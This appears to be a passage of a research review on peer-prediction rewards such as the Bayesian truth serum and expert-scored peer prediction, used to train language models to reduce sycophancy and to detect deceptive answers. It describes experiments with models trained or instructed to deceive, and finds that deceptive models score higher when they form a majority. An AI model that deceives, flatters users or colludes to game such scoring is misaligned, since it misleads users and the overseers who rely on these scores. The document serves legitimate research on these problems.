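| Bayesian truth serum | −19.0 | −18.5 | +13 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | −24.0 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11.3 | +0.5 | −13 |
| Robust, fixed total | +0.2 | −3.6 | −5 |

The first two rules significantly reduced sycophancy with both prompts, but the robust versions didn't with either. Their guarantees might suggest the opposite, since the robust truth serum makes honesty a strict equilibrium in any group of three or more. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the higher payment for rarer answers drives the effect. They don't think it matters whether honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, because no equilibrium pays more than honesty under the robust version with a fixed total, and that version still didn't significantly reduce sycophancy.

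The rules may differ less than the conjecture implies. With two answers, the robust version also favours whichever answer is more common than forecast. As shown earlier, its expected scores for the two answers differ by 4δ(p − y), where p is here the share of the group that gives the first answer and y is the reference's forecast. So the robust version may create the right incentive, but it may be too weak or noisy to learn from.

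Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that noise alone could explain the result. Each robust score depends on one reference and one peer, whereas the Bayesian truth serum averages over all 64 responses. But the Peer Truth Serum also compares each answer with a single peer's, and it worked. Testing four rules on one dataset isn't enough to determine whether noise is the explanation.

#### Results on other models

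The improvement was much less consistent when Mytsyk and colleagues gave the Bayesian truth serum reward to other models of 3 to 4 billion parameters:

| Model | Answers changed, ordinary prompt | Answers changed, forecasting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | −19.0 | −18.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | −9.2 | −12.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.7 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +3.0 | −1.0 |

Only SmolLM3's two results and Phi-3's result with the forecasting prompt were statistically significant. Qwen3 had less room to improve because it initially changed only 10% of its answers. Some of the gains with the forecasting prompt came from better formatting. Before training, Qwen3 gave readable answers to both versions of only 67 of the 100 questions.

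In a second test, the user kept objecting over five turns. All five models held their position for longer after training, and the increase was significant for three of them. But a model that never varies its answer would also score well on two of the test's three parts.

The researchers trained each version with only one random seed and tested only closed questions, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on larger models or in ordinary conversation. They also point out that the reward would preserve any errors in the model's own beliefs.

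### Predicting what another model will write

The truth serum needs a short list of possible answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score free text instead. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely each answer is. To score a respondent's answer A, the expert first estimates the probability of a peer's answer B without seeing A, and then again after seeing it. The respondent earns

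ln Pr(B | A) − ln Pr(B),

added up over all peers and experts. An answer scores well if reading it makes the other answers easier to predict.

An expert who knew the restaurant's probabilities would put the chance of a disappointed peer at 0.25 at first, and at 0.46 after reading a complaint. If the peer complained, the first diner's reward would be ln(0.46/0.25) = 0.61. If he didn't, her reward would be ln(0.54/0.75) = −0.33. A disappointed diner therefore expects 0.10 for reporting honestly and −0.10 for saying "liked".

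With language models, the expert receives three earlier questions with answers from two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, followed by a new question and Alice's answer. The program then calculates the probability that the expert would write Bob's exact answer to the new question. The answers can be several hundred words long and include the reasoning.

#### The equilibrium claim

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any respondent a higher expected score. The average score is the mutual information between two answers, so respondents can't raise it by garbling their answers, and equilibria in which they relabel their answers can again tie with honesty.

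The theorem assumes that the respondents and experts share a prior and that the experts report their true probabilities. The experts must also understand how the respondents answer. If everyone used "yes" to mean "no", for example, the experts would have to expect that. Qiu and colleagues include a reward that would give experts a reason to estimate accurately, but they didn't use it to train the experts in their experiments.

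A second theorem allows for different priors. If there are enough respondents and experts, all drawn from the same population, and their priors don't differ too much, nobody can gain more than a small amount by lying. But the number the theorem requires grows with the number of possible answers. Suppose answers are free text of up to 1,023 standard keyboard characters, and the theorem's two measures of how much beliefs can vary add up to 1. The formula then requires about 800,000 respondents and as many experts for 95% confidence that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no such guarantee for groups as small as those in the experiments, which mostly had a handful of respondents and one expert.

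#### Detecting deceptive answers

In a training experiment, Qiu and colleagues made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected new answers from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and trained the less truthful model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to grade the answers directly, a common method called "LLM-as-a-judge", worked less well.

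Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive answers. Judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the respondents were over 100 times larger than the expert, and generally worked better as the gap widened. The researchers suggest that a strong expert gains little from the respondent's answer because it can often work out the answer itself. A weak expert relies on the respondent much more, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one does more damage.

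The pattern is less clear in some of their results. When they compared an honest and a deceptive version of the same model, the honest one scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The highest figure came from an expert larger than the respondents.

Deceptive answers also differ from incorrect ones. When Qiu and colleagues compared scores with correctness, the correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, −0.04 with a 3-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score slightly lower than incorrect ones. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome are usually low, but this doesn't explain why two of these are negative. The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56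 in general knowledge.

The theorems cover a respondent who lies alone. Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when several lie by varying the number of deceptive models among four respondents. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but deceptive models scored higher when they made up half the group or more. With a 360-million-parameter expert, switching to honesty still raised a model's score, on the whole, even when the other three were deceptive. The models weren't trained to collude, so the experiment doesn't show what they would learn to do if they were.

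### Rewarding the majority's answer

A simpler way to train a model without correct answers is to generate many responses and reward those that agree with the majority. Mytsyk and colleagues describe one such method, test-time reinforcement learning. Researchers have used it to improve reasoning, but Mytsyk and colleagues know of no test of whether it reduces sycophancy.

A majority reward and the truth serum can favour different answers. Suppose 60% of responses repeat the user's view and the typical forecast for that answer is 70%. The majority reward favours the user's view, but the truth serum gives it −0.15 and the other answer 0.29, because the other answer is more common than forecast. If the forecast for the user's view is only 50%, both rewards favour it. The truth serum therefore counteracts a sycophantic majority only if the typical forecast for the majority answer is higher than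 its actual share.

Qiu and colleagues add that majority voting doesn't work for long free-text answers, which are rarely identical, or for two respondents, who can only agree or tie.

### When models make the same mistakes

All these methods rely on how answers relate to one another, so they can fail when many responses share a mistake. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, looked for such mistakes in five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They collected 25 answers per question from each model and combined them using several methods, including a majority vote. No method was consistently more accurate than taking a single answer. On questions about events after the models' training, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

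When several models got a mathematics question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Models' choices were also correlated when they had to pick A, B, C or D in response to random strings of characters, by as much as 0.35 for some pairs. Shared knowledge can't explain these correlations, since there was nothing to know about the strings.

Mytsyk and colleagues cite this study as a reason to reward surprisingly common answers instead of agreement. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested a method that picks the surprisingly common answer and found it unreliable too. On a small set of very hard yes-or-no questions, the opposite of its answer was right 80% of the time. The method requires some respondents who know the truth and expect the majority to be wrong, and the models rarely included any.

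This result is about finding correct answers. It doesn't contradict the reduction in sycophancy, because a model can stop deferring to the user and still be wrong. The result does suggest that sampling 64 responses from one model is more like asking one diner 64 times than asking 64 diners once each. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that making a model's responses more random changed its most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

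Using different models helps if their mistakes differ enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement across models was the best way to choose among twelve candidate answers without access to the correct one, on every benchmark that wasn't already too easy. It attributes this to the models' errors being less correlated. Because the results conflict, it is risky to rely on agreement before using questions with known answers to check how often a particular group of models makes the same mistakes. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, whose summary closely matches Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study, suggests the more modest use of comparing models' answers to flag questions that need a search for evidence or a human check.
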